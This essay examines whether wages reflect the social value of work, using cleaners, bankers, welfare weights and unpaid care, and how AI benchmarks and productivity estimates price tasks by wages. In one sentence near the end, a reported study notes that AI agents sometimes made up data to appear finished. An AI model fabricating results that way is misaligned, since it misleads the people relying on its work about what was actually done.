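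The calculation of the cleaners' figure starts with infection numbers that match those from an experiment by Dancer, White and colleagues (2009), *Measuring the effect of enhanced cleaning in a UK hospital*. They gave one surgical ward an extra cleaner on weekdays for six months, then moved the cleaner to a similar ward for another six. The cleaner concentrated on objects people touch, such as lockers, bed frames and door handles. Four patients caught new infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, during the extra cleaning, compared with nine during normal cleaning. Because the wards had more MRSA patients during the extra cleaning, the researchers would have expected 13 new infections without it. They concluded that the cleaner might have prevented five to nine infections. At £9,000 per infection, that would have saved £45,000 to £81,000, while the cleaner earned £12,320.

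Premise 2 requires this kind of figure, one that measures what one more cleaner adds. By that estimate, each £1 of the cleaner's pay saved between £3.70 and £6.60. But the estimate depends on only 13 infections, and Dancer and colleagues warn readers to interpret such small numbers cautiously. At the pessimistic end of their 95% interval, the cleaner prevented about one infection, which would have cost less than the cleaner's pay.

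The foundation then added something for lives saved and for the cleaners' part in the hospital's work as a whole, because a hospital couldn't function without them. This brought the total to £128,344 a year for each cleaner. But nurses and electricians could claim credit for the same work on the same grounds, and the total would be far more than the hospital achieves. The infection savings are much easier to defend, though the foundation seems to have made a mistake with them. It says that £63,000 of savings works out at £2.30 for every £1 of wages, but a full-time cleaner on the £6.26 an hour it quotes would earn about £12,200 a year, which makes the ratio about £5.

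The bankers' figure is based on the cost of the 2008 financial crisis. The New Economics Foundation estimated the cost to Britain at £2.7 trillion and attributed all of it to the roughly 4,000 financiers with bonuses above £1 million, or £668 million each. Spread over a 20-year career, that is £33.4 million a year. The foundation compared this with £4.71 million a year of value created, which consisted of a share of the City's output, taxes and jobs. Dividing £33.4 million by £4.71 million gives the figure of about £7 in costs for every £1 of value created.

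This result depends almost entirely on blaming these financiers for the whole crisis, with no share assigned to mortgage lenders, regulators or foreign banks. If they caused a tenth of the loss, the foundation's method would show a net benefit, with 71p destroyed for every £1 created. The method also counts some costs and some benefits twice. Lost output reduces tax revenue and so raises government debt, but the foundation added the debt to the lost output. It also added taxes and wages to the City's output, which already includes them.

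The two headline ratios aren't comparable, because one is per £1 of pay and the other is per £1 of value created. If the bankers' net loss of £28.7 million a year were divided by their pay, it would be £14 per £1 for a banker earning £2 million but only £3 for one earning £10 million, so the better-paid banker would look less harmful for doing the same damage. Still, the foundation did count the cost of a financial crisis, which the estimate based on fund fees leaves out.

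*Economic Evaluation of Enhanced Cleaning and Disinfection of Shared Medical Equipment* (Brain, Sivapragasam and colleagues, 2025) now provides better evidence on cleaning. It analysed a randomised trial with 5,002 patients on ten wards of an Australian hospital, where cleaners spent three extra hours a day on shared equipment such as wheelchairs, infusion pumps and commodes. Infections fell from 130 to 100 per 1,000 patients. The programme cost about 50 Australian dollars per patient, most of it for the cleaners' time. Even with that expense included, the hospital's estimated costs were $642,010 lower per 1,000 patients, and every dollar spent saved about $14. The programme still saved money when its assumed effect was halved.

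The trial took place at one hospital, where clinical staff had rarely cleaned this equipment, so the extra hours went to an unusually neglected task. An hour spent on floors that are already clean would achieve much less.

One possible reason hospitals don't hire more cleaners, despite savings this large, is that the savings are mostly the cost of days in hospital. When a patient leaves sooner and another takes the bed, the hospital treats more people but has no more money to pay cleaners. Savings that do go to the hospital aren't strictly an externality, because the hospital buys the cleaning, but the patients' better health is. Brain and colleagues note that hospitals fund the cleaning but don't benefit directly when patients live longer. A cleaning company that charges by floor area doesn't gain from the savings or from the patients' better health.

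If the savings in the British experiment applied to the cleaner on $17, an hour of cleaning would save between $62 and $112 in treatment costs, or about $12 at the pessimistic end of the interval. Cleaning the car park stairs wouldn't produce these savings. An hour of the analyst's work is worth $40 if the estimate for finance is right and $60 if the work has no externality. An hour of well-targeted hospital cleaning could therefore be worth more than an hour of the analyst's work, even though the cleaner is paid less, but the evidence is too limited to be confident.

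### Whether bargaining can fix this

Lockwood and colleagues used zero when they found no clear evidence because they started from an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that people affected by an externality can bargain with whoever causes it until the price includes it.

Suppose one more hour of cleaning would save a health insurer $30 in treatment and cost the cleaning company $17 in labour. If the insurer pays the company $20 for the extra hour, the insurer gains $10 and the company gains $3. The benefit is no longer an externality because the insurer is paying for it. Bargaining can also prevent harm. If a shop gains $20 from a night delivery that costs the hotel next door $50 in refunds to guests, the hotel can pay the shop $30 to wait until morning. A hospital that employs its own cleaners and pays for its own patients' treatment doesn't need to bargain, because it already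 has reason to consider how cleaning affects treatment costs.

This reply works well when a few people are affected and they know it, but much less well for infections. In the Australian trial, the extra cleaning spared about 30 patients in every 1,000, and nobody could have identified those 30 in advance so that they could bargain. For medical research, many of the people who will benefit haven't been born. So bargaining is least able to deal with the largest externality in the table. A lack of measurements is also a poor reason to assume that an occupation has no effect on public health.

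Even a successful bargain may not raise the wage. The company provides another hour of cleaning because the insurer offers $20, but if plenty of people will clean for $17, the company still pays the cleaner $17. People can also offer only what they can afford, so a bargain among people with very different incomes has the same problem as premise 5.

### The same care for a poorer client

Suppose two care workers in different towns each spend an hour helping an elderly client wash and dress. Both clients benefit equally. One client has an income of $80,000 a year and would pay up to $40 for the hour, while the other has an income of $20,000 and would pay up to $10. If each client pays that maximum and the towns are too far apart for the care workers to switch towns, one care worker earns four times as much as the other for the same work.

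When care workers in a town all earn the same wage, differences in clients' income affect who gets care. At $17 an hour, the richer client might buy help with washing, then help with cooking, and then an hour of company that is worth just $17 to them. The poorer client, who would pay only $10 for help with washing, gets none. A care worker who works for whoever pays the $17 wage will spend the hour chatting with the richer client while the poorer one goes unwashed.

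Welfare weights try to correct for this by counting a dollar for more when it comes from someone with less. A common formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^μ

where μ, the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, someone with twice the income gets half the benefit from an extra dollar. With a reference income of $40,000, the richer client's dollars then count for 50 cents each and the poorer client's for $2, so both hours of care are worth $20.

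The weights depend heavily on μ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's rules for judging public spending, mentions estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. The guidance uses μ to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer, but μ can also be used to compare rich and poor people today.

| μ | Richer client's hour | Poorer client's hour |
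|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $40 | $10 |
| 1.0 | $20 | $20 |
| 1.3 | $16 | $25 |
| 1.5 | $14 | $28 |

At 1.3 and 1.5, the poorer client benefits more from the hour. If money matters that much more to poor people, someone who would give up $10 out of $20,000 must need the care more than someone who would give up $40 out of $80,000.

No experiment can settle the right value of μ. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that there is no objective way to compare two people's wellbeing, and that every method of estimating the weights needs strong assumptions. He concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement. He also thinks the weights should depend on more than income, and should probably be smaller for older people than for younger people with the same income, partly because older people have fewer years left.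 That would reduce the value of both hours of care in the example. Leaving the weights out is also a judgement, because it is equivalent to setting μ at zero.

The person who pays for a service, or uses it, may not be the one who ends up better off. The British Department for Transport's study *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass into others. If a better bus service makes a poor neighbourhood more attractive, for example, landlords may raise the rent. Giving the passengers' benefit a high weight would then exaggerate how much poor people gain.

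For the analyst and the cleaner, premise 5 could account for the entire difference in pay. With μ at 1.0, their hours would be equally valuable if the analyst's clients were 3.5 times as rich as the hospital's patients. With μ at 1.5, 2.3 times would be enough. An analyst who advises wealthy families could easily have clients that rich, while one who works for a pension fund may serve people with ordinary incomes. This problem affects hospital cleaning less than home care, because taxes or insurance usually pay for the cleaning and the amount doesn't depend on what each patient can afford.

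The same problem affects the estimates of externalities. The 16.7% for research is based on what Americans would pay to live longer, and it is large partly because Americans are rich. The same method would give a smaller figure for research that added as many years to the lives of much poorer people.

### Work without a wage

Someone who cooks for a family or looks after a parent at home earns nothing for it, so measuring worth by pay values this work at zero. Two common ways to value it better are replacement cost, which is what the household would have to pay someone else to do the task, and the forgone wage, which is what the person could have earned in the same time.

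Suppose the analyst and the cleaner each spend an hour at home cooking the same meal for their families, and a hired cook would make it for $18. Each hour of cooking is worth $18 at replacement cost, but at the forgone wage the analyst's hour is worth $60 and the cleaner's $17.

The methods disagree because the forgone wage measures the opportunity cost of the hour when paid work is the alternative, while replacement cost is closer to the value of what the hour produced. The forgone wage can still reveal something about value. If the analyst could have worked an extra hour and chose to cook, being at home must have been worth at least the $60, less tax. But part of that value may be the pleasure of cooking or of seeing the family. Many people also don't have this choice. A retired person who can't find a job has a forgone wage of zero, even if they cook the same meal.

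Replacement cost depends on what counts as a replacement. The New Economics Foundation assumes that one nursery worker looks after five children. If that worker earns $17 an hour, an hour of care for one child costs $3.40 in wages. A nanny on the same wage who looks after only that child costs $17, and if the analyst stays at home to look after the child, the forgone wage is $60. The three services also differ somewhat, since a nursery offers other children to play with and a parent knows the child better.

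Using the wages of cleaners and carers to value unpaid work also carries over any flaws in those wages. If prejudice keeps carers' pay down, it makes unpaid care look less valuable too. The $17 figure is the price of a little more care when families already provide so much for free. If every family tried to hire someone instead, there wouldn't be nearly enough carers at that wage.

Ignoring unpaid work can also distort estimates of the value of paid work. The New Economics Foundation credits each nursery worker with £78,347 a year that parents could not otherwise have earned. These earnings make up most of the value behind its claim that nursery workers generate over £7 for every £1 they are paid. The foundation subtracts nothing for the care that parents stop providing. If parents' time at home were worth half of what they earn at work, the gain would be about £39,000.

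The choice of method can change who seems to contribute more. The foundation cites a 2005 British survey in which people with the lowest incomes did 82 minutes more housework a day than people with higher incomes. Suppose the cleaner does three hours a day and the analyst does 82 minutes less. At a replacement cost of $18 an hour, the cleaner's housework is worth $54 a day and the analyst's about $29. Valued at the wage each forgoes, the cleaner's is worth $51 and the analyst's $98.

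## What people and AI developers infer from pay

People who compare an analyst on $60 an hour with a cleaner on $17 may draw conclusions about how much each worker contributes, though few work through five premises first. Enke used surveys and an experiment to measure how much people do this and to find out why.

### How much pay sways people's judgments

In two of the surveys, about 210 people each saw 30 jobs, drawn at random from a list of 259 American occupations. They read a one-sentence description of each job but got no information about pay. One group rated from 0 to 100 how much the work contributes to society, and the other rated how much respect people deserve for doing it.

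Ratings of occupations' contribution and of respect for them had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, even though different people gave the two sets of ratings. Occupations' median income correlated much more weakly with perceived contribution (0.26) and respect (0.31). Income therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in perceived contribution. Nurses, firefighters and aircraft mechanics scored high on both scales, while actuaries, insurance underwriters and telemarketers scored low. People evidently don't judge an occupation's worth by pay alone, since actuaries earn far more than most firefighters.

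A correlation also can't show that pay influenced anyone, since some well-paid jobs may contribute more and people may have noticed. So Enke showed another 1,258 people an example of what someone in each job might earn, chosen at random from the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile of pay in that occupation. Because the job stayed the same, any consistent difference in its ratings had to come from the pay figure.

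Showing pay at the 90th percentile instead of the 10th raised the rating by 1.34 points for familiar occupations and 2.55 points for unfamiliar ones. Both effects are small compared with the differences between occupations, whose average ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The total influence of pay could be larger, since people already have some idea of what jobs pay and seeing one number may not change it much.

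The familiar occupations included barbers, nurses and childcare workers, and the unfamiliar ones included materials engineers and actuaries. People tend to know less about jobs that are further from the final customer. In Enke's example, a haircut is easier to appreciate than the work of an engineer who improves production at a firm that supplies scissors to salons. People also tend to know less about well-paid jobs, so they rely on pay most where it is likely to be high.

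In Enke's model, relying on pay is reasonable up to a point. If markets are competitive, the wage reveals the market value of the work, and only the unpriced part is uncertain. Someone comparing two jobs should then combine the gap in pay with their own estimate of the gap in contribution:

perceived gap = θ × gap in pay + (1 − θ) × own estimate of the gap

The weight θ is larger when the person's own estimate is less reliable, and smaller when unpriced value varies more between jobs. Suppose someone who has seen both jobs thinks an hour of cleaning and an hour of analysis are worth the same. If θ is 0.5, learning that the analyst earns $43 more an hour should lead them to value the analyst's hour at $21.50 more. If they know the work well and θ is 0.1, they should value it at only $4.30 more. This reasoning requires premise 1, so the estimates of people who follow it will also include any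 effect of monopsony on pay.

Public esteem would normally let employers pay less for admired work, as other attractive features of a job do. If esteem follows pay instead, well-paid jobs offer both, and Enke's model implies that too many people then enter jobs that pay well but have little unpriced value. Enke derives this result mathematically, and his surveys don't test it.

### A market where the price should not have counted

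Unfamiliar occupations may differ from familiar ones in other ways, so Enke also created a small market in which he controlled how hard it was to compare people's work.

Three producers each had an imaginary plot of land and needed water, soil and fertiliser to grow a crop. Each could make only one of the three, by doing a tedious task on a computer: setting sliders, following a moving dot with the cursor, or hitting the space bar to kick a virtual ball. They bought the other two from one another at prices that balanced supply and demand. Each unit of crop was worth $1, and the harvest from a plot was

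harvest = ln(water/2 × soil/15 × fertiliser/250 + 1)

The formula multiplies the quantities of the three inputs, so a plot that lacks any one of them produces nothing. Each producer was therefore indispensable, just as the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse are each indispensable to an operation.

Other participants, called spectators, saw what task each producer had done, how much work they did, how much they produced and what they earned from selling it. The spectators divided 100 points among the three producers according to how much each had contributed to the group, and wrote each producer a short message. Each of the 778 spectators judged three markets.

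In an invented example, a producer makes 100 gallons of water, which sells for $2.50 at 2.5 cents a gallon or $5 at 5 cents. The plots get the same water and produce the same crop at either price, so the higher price only moves an extra $2.50 from the buyers to the seller. In an ordinary market, a high price can suggest that buyers badly need more of something. Here the spectators had the formula and could see the quantities, so the price added nothing to what they could work out about the harvest.

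Spectators gave earnings a lot of weight anyway. For the same amount of work, a producer who earned twice as much got about 7.4 more points. Enke then made the work easier to compare, either by having all three producers do the same task or by showing spectators how long each producer's work typically takes. In these versions, doubling a producer's earnings added only about 3.7 points, and the weight on the amount of work rose by about 80%. The tone of the messages also depended less on earnings. Envy or deference towards high earners can't easily explain these changes, because neither should weaken when the work becomes easier to compare.

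Enke acknowledges that the reliance on price counts as a mistake only if the spectators were judging what the producers made, rather than how tedious it was to make, and remembered the formula. The formula also doesn't determine how to divide the 100 points, since all three were needed for any harvest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people use prices when work is hard to compare than that any particular division of points was wrong.

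All these results measure only beliefs about contribution, so the correlation of 0.26 doesn't show that better-paid occupations do more good, nor do the high ratings for nurses show what nurses achieve. The results do suggest a problem with asking the public to supply the weights for job evaluation, because their answers would bring some of the influence of pay back into the evaluation, especially for work that few people see.

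### Pay as a yardstick for AI

AI developers who want to know how useful their systems are have much the same problem as the spectators, because they must compare tasks as different as a legal brief and a nursing care plan. They often use prices too. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles put less emphasis on the idea, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the phrase "economically valuable work" remains common. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, for example, apply it to tests in fields such as investment banking, corporate law and medicine.

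The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy consists of 300 hours of cleaning at $17 an hour and 100 hours of analysis at $60 an hour. An AI system that did all the analysis and none of the cleaning would do 25% of the work measured in hours but 54% measured in wages, so it would meet the definition only if work is measured in wages. If "economically valuable" means paid, neither measure includes cooking for one's own family.

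OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses total wages to help choose which occupations it covers. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

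Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so the list includes registered nurses ($323 billion) as well as lawyers ($137 billion). Cleaners could not qualify, whatever their total wages, because their work is physical. The benchmark also covers only part of nurses' work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a care plan as an example of a nursing task, but the benchmark excludes all hands-on care, even though the wages that put nurses on the list pay for both.

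Wages help to determine which occupations are in the benchmark, but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, affect the overall score as much as software developers, who earn $239 billion. Concierges qualified because real estate, at 13.8% of GDP, passes the 5% threshold and few of its other digital occupations earn more in total. Professional services accounts for a smaller share of GDP (8.1%), but its five occupations earn $741 billion in total, compared with $62 billion for the five in real estate.

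Patwardhan and colleagues also gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes a professional by the median hourly wage in that occupation. On the tasks that experts graded, the human work cost $361 on average, and the work of OpenAI's then-new GPT-5 model cost about 76 cents. Having an expert check the model's work cost another $86. After including that check and the cost of the expert redoing the task whenever the model's version was worse, the saving was about 15%.

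The $361 is what an employer would pay for a person's time. It would be the same if the finished document were useless, and would double if the document took twice as long to write.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies similar prices to what people do with AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed, without AI, for each task in 100,000 conversations. It then multiplied that time by the average wage in the relevant occupation. The average management task came to $133 and the average food preparation task to $8. The management task counts for about 17 times as much because it was about four times as long and managers' hourly pay is about four times as high.

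To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a standard result about adding up improvements in different activities. When the improvements are small, the total gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains, with each one weighted by its share of the economy. Anthropic used shares of the American wage bill as the weights. Suppose an occupation earns 1% of all wages and spends 20% of its time writing reports, and AI cuts the time per report to a fifth. Anthropic measures that gain as ln(5), or about 1.61, so the contribution to output per hour is

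1% × 20% × 1.61 = 0.32%

That is about 0.03% a year over ten years. Adding up all the tasks in the sample gave 1.8% a year, which would roughly double recent growth in output per hour. The estimate assumes that everyone adopts the models of late 2025 within ten years and that those models never improve. It also leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work outside the conversation. When Anthropic later allowed for how reliably Claude completes tasks, the figure fell to about 1.0%, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*.

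### What an hour saved is worth

The economy with 300 hours of cleaning and 100 hours of analysis has a wage bill of $11,100. If an AI system saves ten hours of analysis and a robot saves ten hours of cleaning, then weighted by wages, the first saving counts as $600, or 5.4% of the wage bill, and the second as $170, or 1.5%. Each hour of analysis saved counts 3.5 times as much as each hour of cleaning.

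This ratio is right for predicting how much employers will save. It is also reasonable for predicting GDP, which measures output at market prices, so Anthropic's choice of weights suits the question it asked. But treating the result as a gain in welfare requires all five premises.

The ranking could easily be different. If the workers use the ten hours they save to do more of the same job, the extra cleaning could be worth more than the extra analysis, based on the last section's estimates for hospital cleaning and finance. Those estimates are uncertain, but weighting by wages would hide the difference even if they were exact.

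Wage weights also miss what people do with AI at home. Anthropic (2026) found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that people tend to ask for advice about sleep in the hours before dawn. Better dinners and better sleep add to people's welfare but are not part of any occupation's wage bill.

### The wage bill as a forecast of AI revenue

Wages help predict who will pay for AI. An employer who spends $60 on an hour of analysis may pay $30 for a machine to do the same work, but is unlikely to pay $30 to replace an hour of cleaning that costs $17. It therefore makes sense for AI developers to look for customers in occupations with high pay and many workers.

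Some analysts think developers should aim at revenue more directly. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a few sectors will provide most of the first trillion dollars of AI revenue. They test models in fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add in a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the most expensive models.

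That criticism of using GDP shares to predict revenue is fair, but expected revenue is no better than wages as a guide to social value. The list includes both trading and biology, even though finance and medical research seem to have externalities of opposite signs.

Even as a forecast of revenue, the wage bill is seriously flawed, because it uses the price of the work before machines can do it. The imaginary town pays its sixty analysts $3,600 an hour in total. The value of an analyst's hour there falls by $6 with each additional ten analysts, from $90 for the first ten to $60 for the sixth ten. If this pattern continues and competing AI companies offer equally good analysis for $20 an hour, including the cost of checking it, the town will buy more analysis until another hour is worth less than $20.

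| | Analysts at $60 | Machines at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of analysis bought | 60 | 120 |
| Value to clients | $4,500 | $6,840 |
| Amount clients spend | $3,600 | $2,400 |
| Left for clients | $900 | $4,440 |

The town uses twice as much analysis and spends a third less on it. A forecast based on the old wage bill would overstate that spending by $1,200 an hour. It would overstate the AI companies' revenue by more, since part of the $20 pays people to check the work. Clients gain $3,540 an hour that isn't counted in the companies' revenue. Together, the sixty analysts lose up to $3,600 an hour in wages, depending on what other work they find.

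The $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's occupations earn is a poor estimate of what AI companies could earn by doing the same work. When the price of a task falls from $361 to 76 cents, buyers would have to buy 474 times as many tasks to keep total spending the same.

However, a company's revenue could approach or even exceed the wage bill. With no competitors, the company could charge the town just under $60 an hour and collect nearly the whole $3,600. Revenue could exceed the wage bill if people want far more analysis once it is cheap. If the value of an hour fell by only $1 with each additional ten hours, instead of $6, the town would buy 460 hours at $20 an hour and spend $9,200. Current wages aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth, because they reflect what the last hour is worth today, not how quickly the value of further hours would fall.

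## The price of machine labour and the ceiling it sets on wages

If an AI system can do an hour of the analyst's work for $20, the employer has little reason to keep paying the analyst $60, even though the analysis is as useful as before. How far the wage falls depends on what the machine's work costs the employer, which is often much more than the AI company charges for it.

### What an acceptable result costs

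An employer needs a report it can use, so the figure to compare with a wage is the cost of an acceptable result:

cost per acceptable result = machine + checking + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work)

The last section's estimate that GPT-5 saves about 15% on professional tasks comes from this formula. Patwardhan and colleagues also applied it to an older model, GPT-4o, which cost only about 7 cents a task. Experts preferred its work to a professional's just 12.5% of the time. With $86 for checking and $361 for redoing the task, the average cost comes to about

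$0.07 + $86 + 87.5% × $361 = $402

The employer would have saved $41 by giving the task straight to the professional. At these prices, even a free model has to succeed about 24% of the time to be worth checking. If an expert checks everything, even a perfect model can't bring the cost below $86. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that checking time would keep GPT-5 from making this work more than 3.6 times faster, however good its answers were.

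By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9% on Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 39% for GPT-5, though the newer figure may count ties as successes. If the model cost about $1 a task, a 70.9% success rate would bring the total cost to $192, a little over half the cost of the professional.

The cost also depends on what the employer will accept. The 15% estimate counts a task as a failure whenever the expert preferred the human version. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures most often rated the work acceptable but worse than the professional's. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An employer who redid only that share of the failures would pay about $151 a task instead of $307, but would also accept many documents that a professional would have done better. Fortune (2026) describes a similar pattern in an MIT study of 41 models on more than 11,000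 tasks. The models often met the minimum standard a manager would accept without edits, but struggled to produce good work.

Employers can also save money by not checking the machine's work. In an example of Lijo's, an analyst needs 90 minutes to write a short brief by hand. One analyst checks an AI draft against the original documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. At $60 an hour, the three methods cost $90, $34 and $6 in wages. But the $6 brief still contains the two wrong figures, and if they cost anyone more than $28 to sort out, that brief is more expensive than the checked one.

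How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage an error does. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model is more reliable than that, the employer would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error. Until models reach that level, better ones mostly make the work faster rather than more accurate, because a sensible worker responds to a better model by checking less.

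People may also trust a model too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer instead of a person. When he told the reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he told it the true rate.

Much of the price of machine labour therefore consists of wages for the people who check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this share to grow, because computing keeps getting cheaper while the human time available for checking is limited. Setting up the checks also takes labour. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which tested AI on engineering tasks, the largest cost was the labour of writing and calibrating tests for each new type of task, and the smallest was electricity.

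### What firms spend on AI

The machine's share of the cost has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer to a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and about threefold a year on another.

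Prices also differ between models that perform equally well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but cost $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. But at its highest setting, Astra cost about 60% more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The best available performance can therefore become more expensive even while the price of a given level of performance falls.

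Some cost comparisons between AI and human workers leave out the quality of the result. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* reports a study in which AI agents cost 90% to 96% less than people and finished 88% faster. But people succeeded significantly more often, and the agents sometimes made up data to appear to have finished. The reported saving is therefore per attempt, and must be smaller per acceptable result.

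A few employers spend more on computing than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* that his team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". His team works on deep learning, which needs a great deal of computing whoever writes the code, so the comparison doesn't show that AI costs more than a person for the same task. A large bill can also mean that a firm is buying far more work than its staff could have done.

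Bills this large are rare. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks the AI spending of more than 70,000 American firms. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top 1% of firms spent $7,205 per employee in August 2026, down from $7,976 in July. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts the median firm's spending at $11.38 per employee a month, and notes that even the top 1% spend less than half of an engineer's typical salary. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in all of 2026.

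### What a robot costs

Physical work usually requires equipment, and the equipment's cost per hour depends on how much the employer uses it. Suppose the floor-cleaning robot from the first section costs $50,000 to buy, lasts five years, and costs $6 an hour to power, repair and supervise (these figures are invented).

| Hours of use a year | Equipment cost per hour | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
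| 500 | $20.00 | $26.00 |
| 1,250 | $8.00 | $14.00 |
| 4,000 | $2.50 | $8.50 |

The robot is cheaper than a cleaner paid $17 an hour only if the company uses it for more than about 900 hours a year. A large hospital could easily do that, but a small clinic probably couldn't. If a person also has to redo a tenth of the robot's work, that adds another $1.70 an hour to the robot's cost.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision systems could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Progress since 2024 may have made that estimate out of date, but a machine that can do a task still isn't necessarily worth buying.

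### Why the machine's cost limits the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, sets out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. His model treats human and machine labour as two ways of getting the same work done:

X = L + Q/α

Here *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the number of hours people work, and *Q* is the amount of compute (computing resources) that AI systems use. α is the amount of compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If α is 40, then ten hours of human work and 200 units of compute produce 10 + 200/40 = 15 hours' worth of work.

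An employer who wants one more hour's worth can pay a person the wage *W*, or buy α units of compute at a price *p* each. If the person costs more, the employer buys compute, and if the compute costs more, the employer hires the person. When employers use both for the same task, the two must therefore cost the same:

W = p × α

In Restrepo's model, the wage equals the value of the compute that the worker saves. The value of a unit of compute, *p*, is what it could produce in its best alternative use. The wage stays above zero even when a machine can do the whole job, because the compute the machine would need could produce something else.

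Some work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than this ceiling. Suppose replacing a museum guide for an hour would take $50 of compute. If plenty of people will do the job for $15, the guide earns $15 and the museum has no reason to automate. If the wage rose above $50, the museum would automate. Restrepo concludes that such jobs stay human because so many people can do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

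### What happens when machines improve

The number α falls when AI systems learn to do the same work with less compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Those gains were in training, but running a model can also become more efficient.

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1, and it takes 60 units to replace an hour of analysis and 17 to replace an hour of cleaning. If machines already do some of each, the hourly wage is $60 for analysis and $17 for cleaning. A better algorithm then halves α for analysis, from 60 to 30. The table shows how wages change, in dollars of constant purchasing power.

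| | Value of a unit of compute | Analyst's wage | Cleaner's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1.00 | $60 | $17 |
| α halves for analysis, a tiny part of the economy | $1.00 | $30 | $17 |
| α halves for analysis, half of the economy | $1.41 | $42 | $24 |
| α halves for all work | $2.00 | $60 | $17 |

In the second row, the analyst's wage falls by half because an hour of the analyst's time saves only $30 of compute. In the third row, spending is always split equally between analysis and cleaning. Compute can then produce more overall, so each unit is worth more, and the cleaner gains because cleaning still saves 17 units. In the last row, each worker saves half as much compute as before, but each unit is worth twice as much, so wages don't change.

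Cheaper machine labour therefore doesn't have to reduce everyone's pay. In this model, workers lose when machines improve faster at their work than at work in general. They can limit the loss by moving to tasks that are harder to automate. If the analyst in the second row could also advise clients in person, and replacing an hour of that advice took 45 units of compute, the analyst could earn $45 instead of $30.

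Pay can fall suddenly. Before machines can do analysis at all, analysts may earn far more than the compute that would replace them will cost, because only they can do the work. They lose that extra pay once a new algorithm automates the last task that requires their skill. If the algorithms already exist but compute is scarce, compute is expensive at first and wages adjust gradually.

Even if wages don't fall, they can become a tiny share of income. Suppose people's work is worth $3,000 and compute produces another $3,000, so workers receive half of all income. If compute grows until it produces $297,000, workers still receive $3,000, but that is now 1% of the total. Restrepo expects this share to approach zero as compute keeps growing.

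Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower total wages than in an economy without AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, because Restrepo compares full automation with no AI, which doesn't show that workers would gain from moving beyond today's partial automation. They also suggest that the owners of AI companies could become so politically powerful that workers no longer receive their marginal product. Even if total wages rise, the wages of particular groups can fall.

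### Why having a comparative advantage may not be enough

People can do useful work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a server can write ten financial reports or two care plans in an hour, while a person can write one of either. If the person writes a care plan, that frees half an hour of server time, enough for five reports. If the person writes a report instead, that frees six minutes, enough for only a fifth of a care plan. So the person is more useful writing care plans. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in care plans, because the person is less far behind the machine at those than at reports.

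The person is worth hiring at any wage below the cost of half an hour of server time, which is $30 if the server costs $60 an hour and $3 if it costs $6. The person has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but nobody can live on $3 an hour. A minimum wage would make it illegal to offer the job, and many people would rather spend the hour at home. Comparative advantage implies only that a person is worth hiring at some wage.

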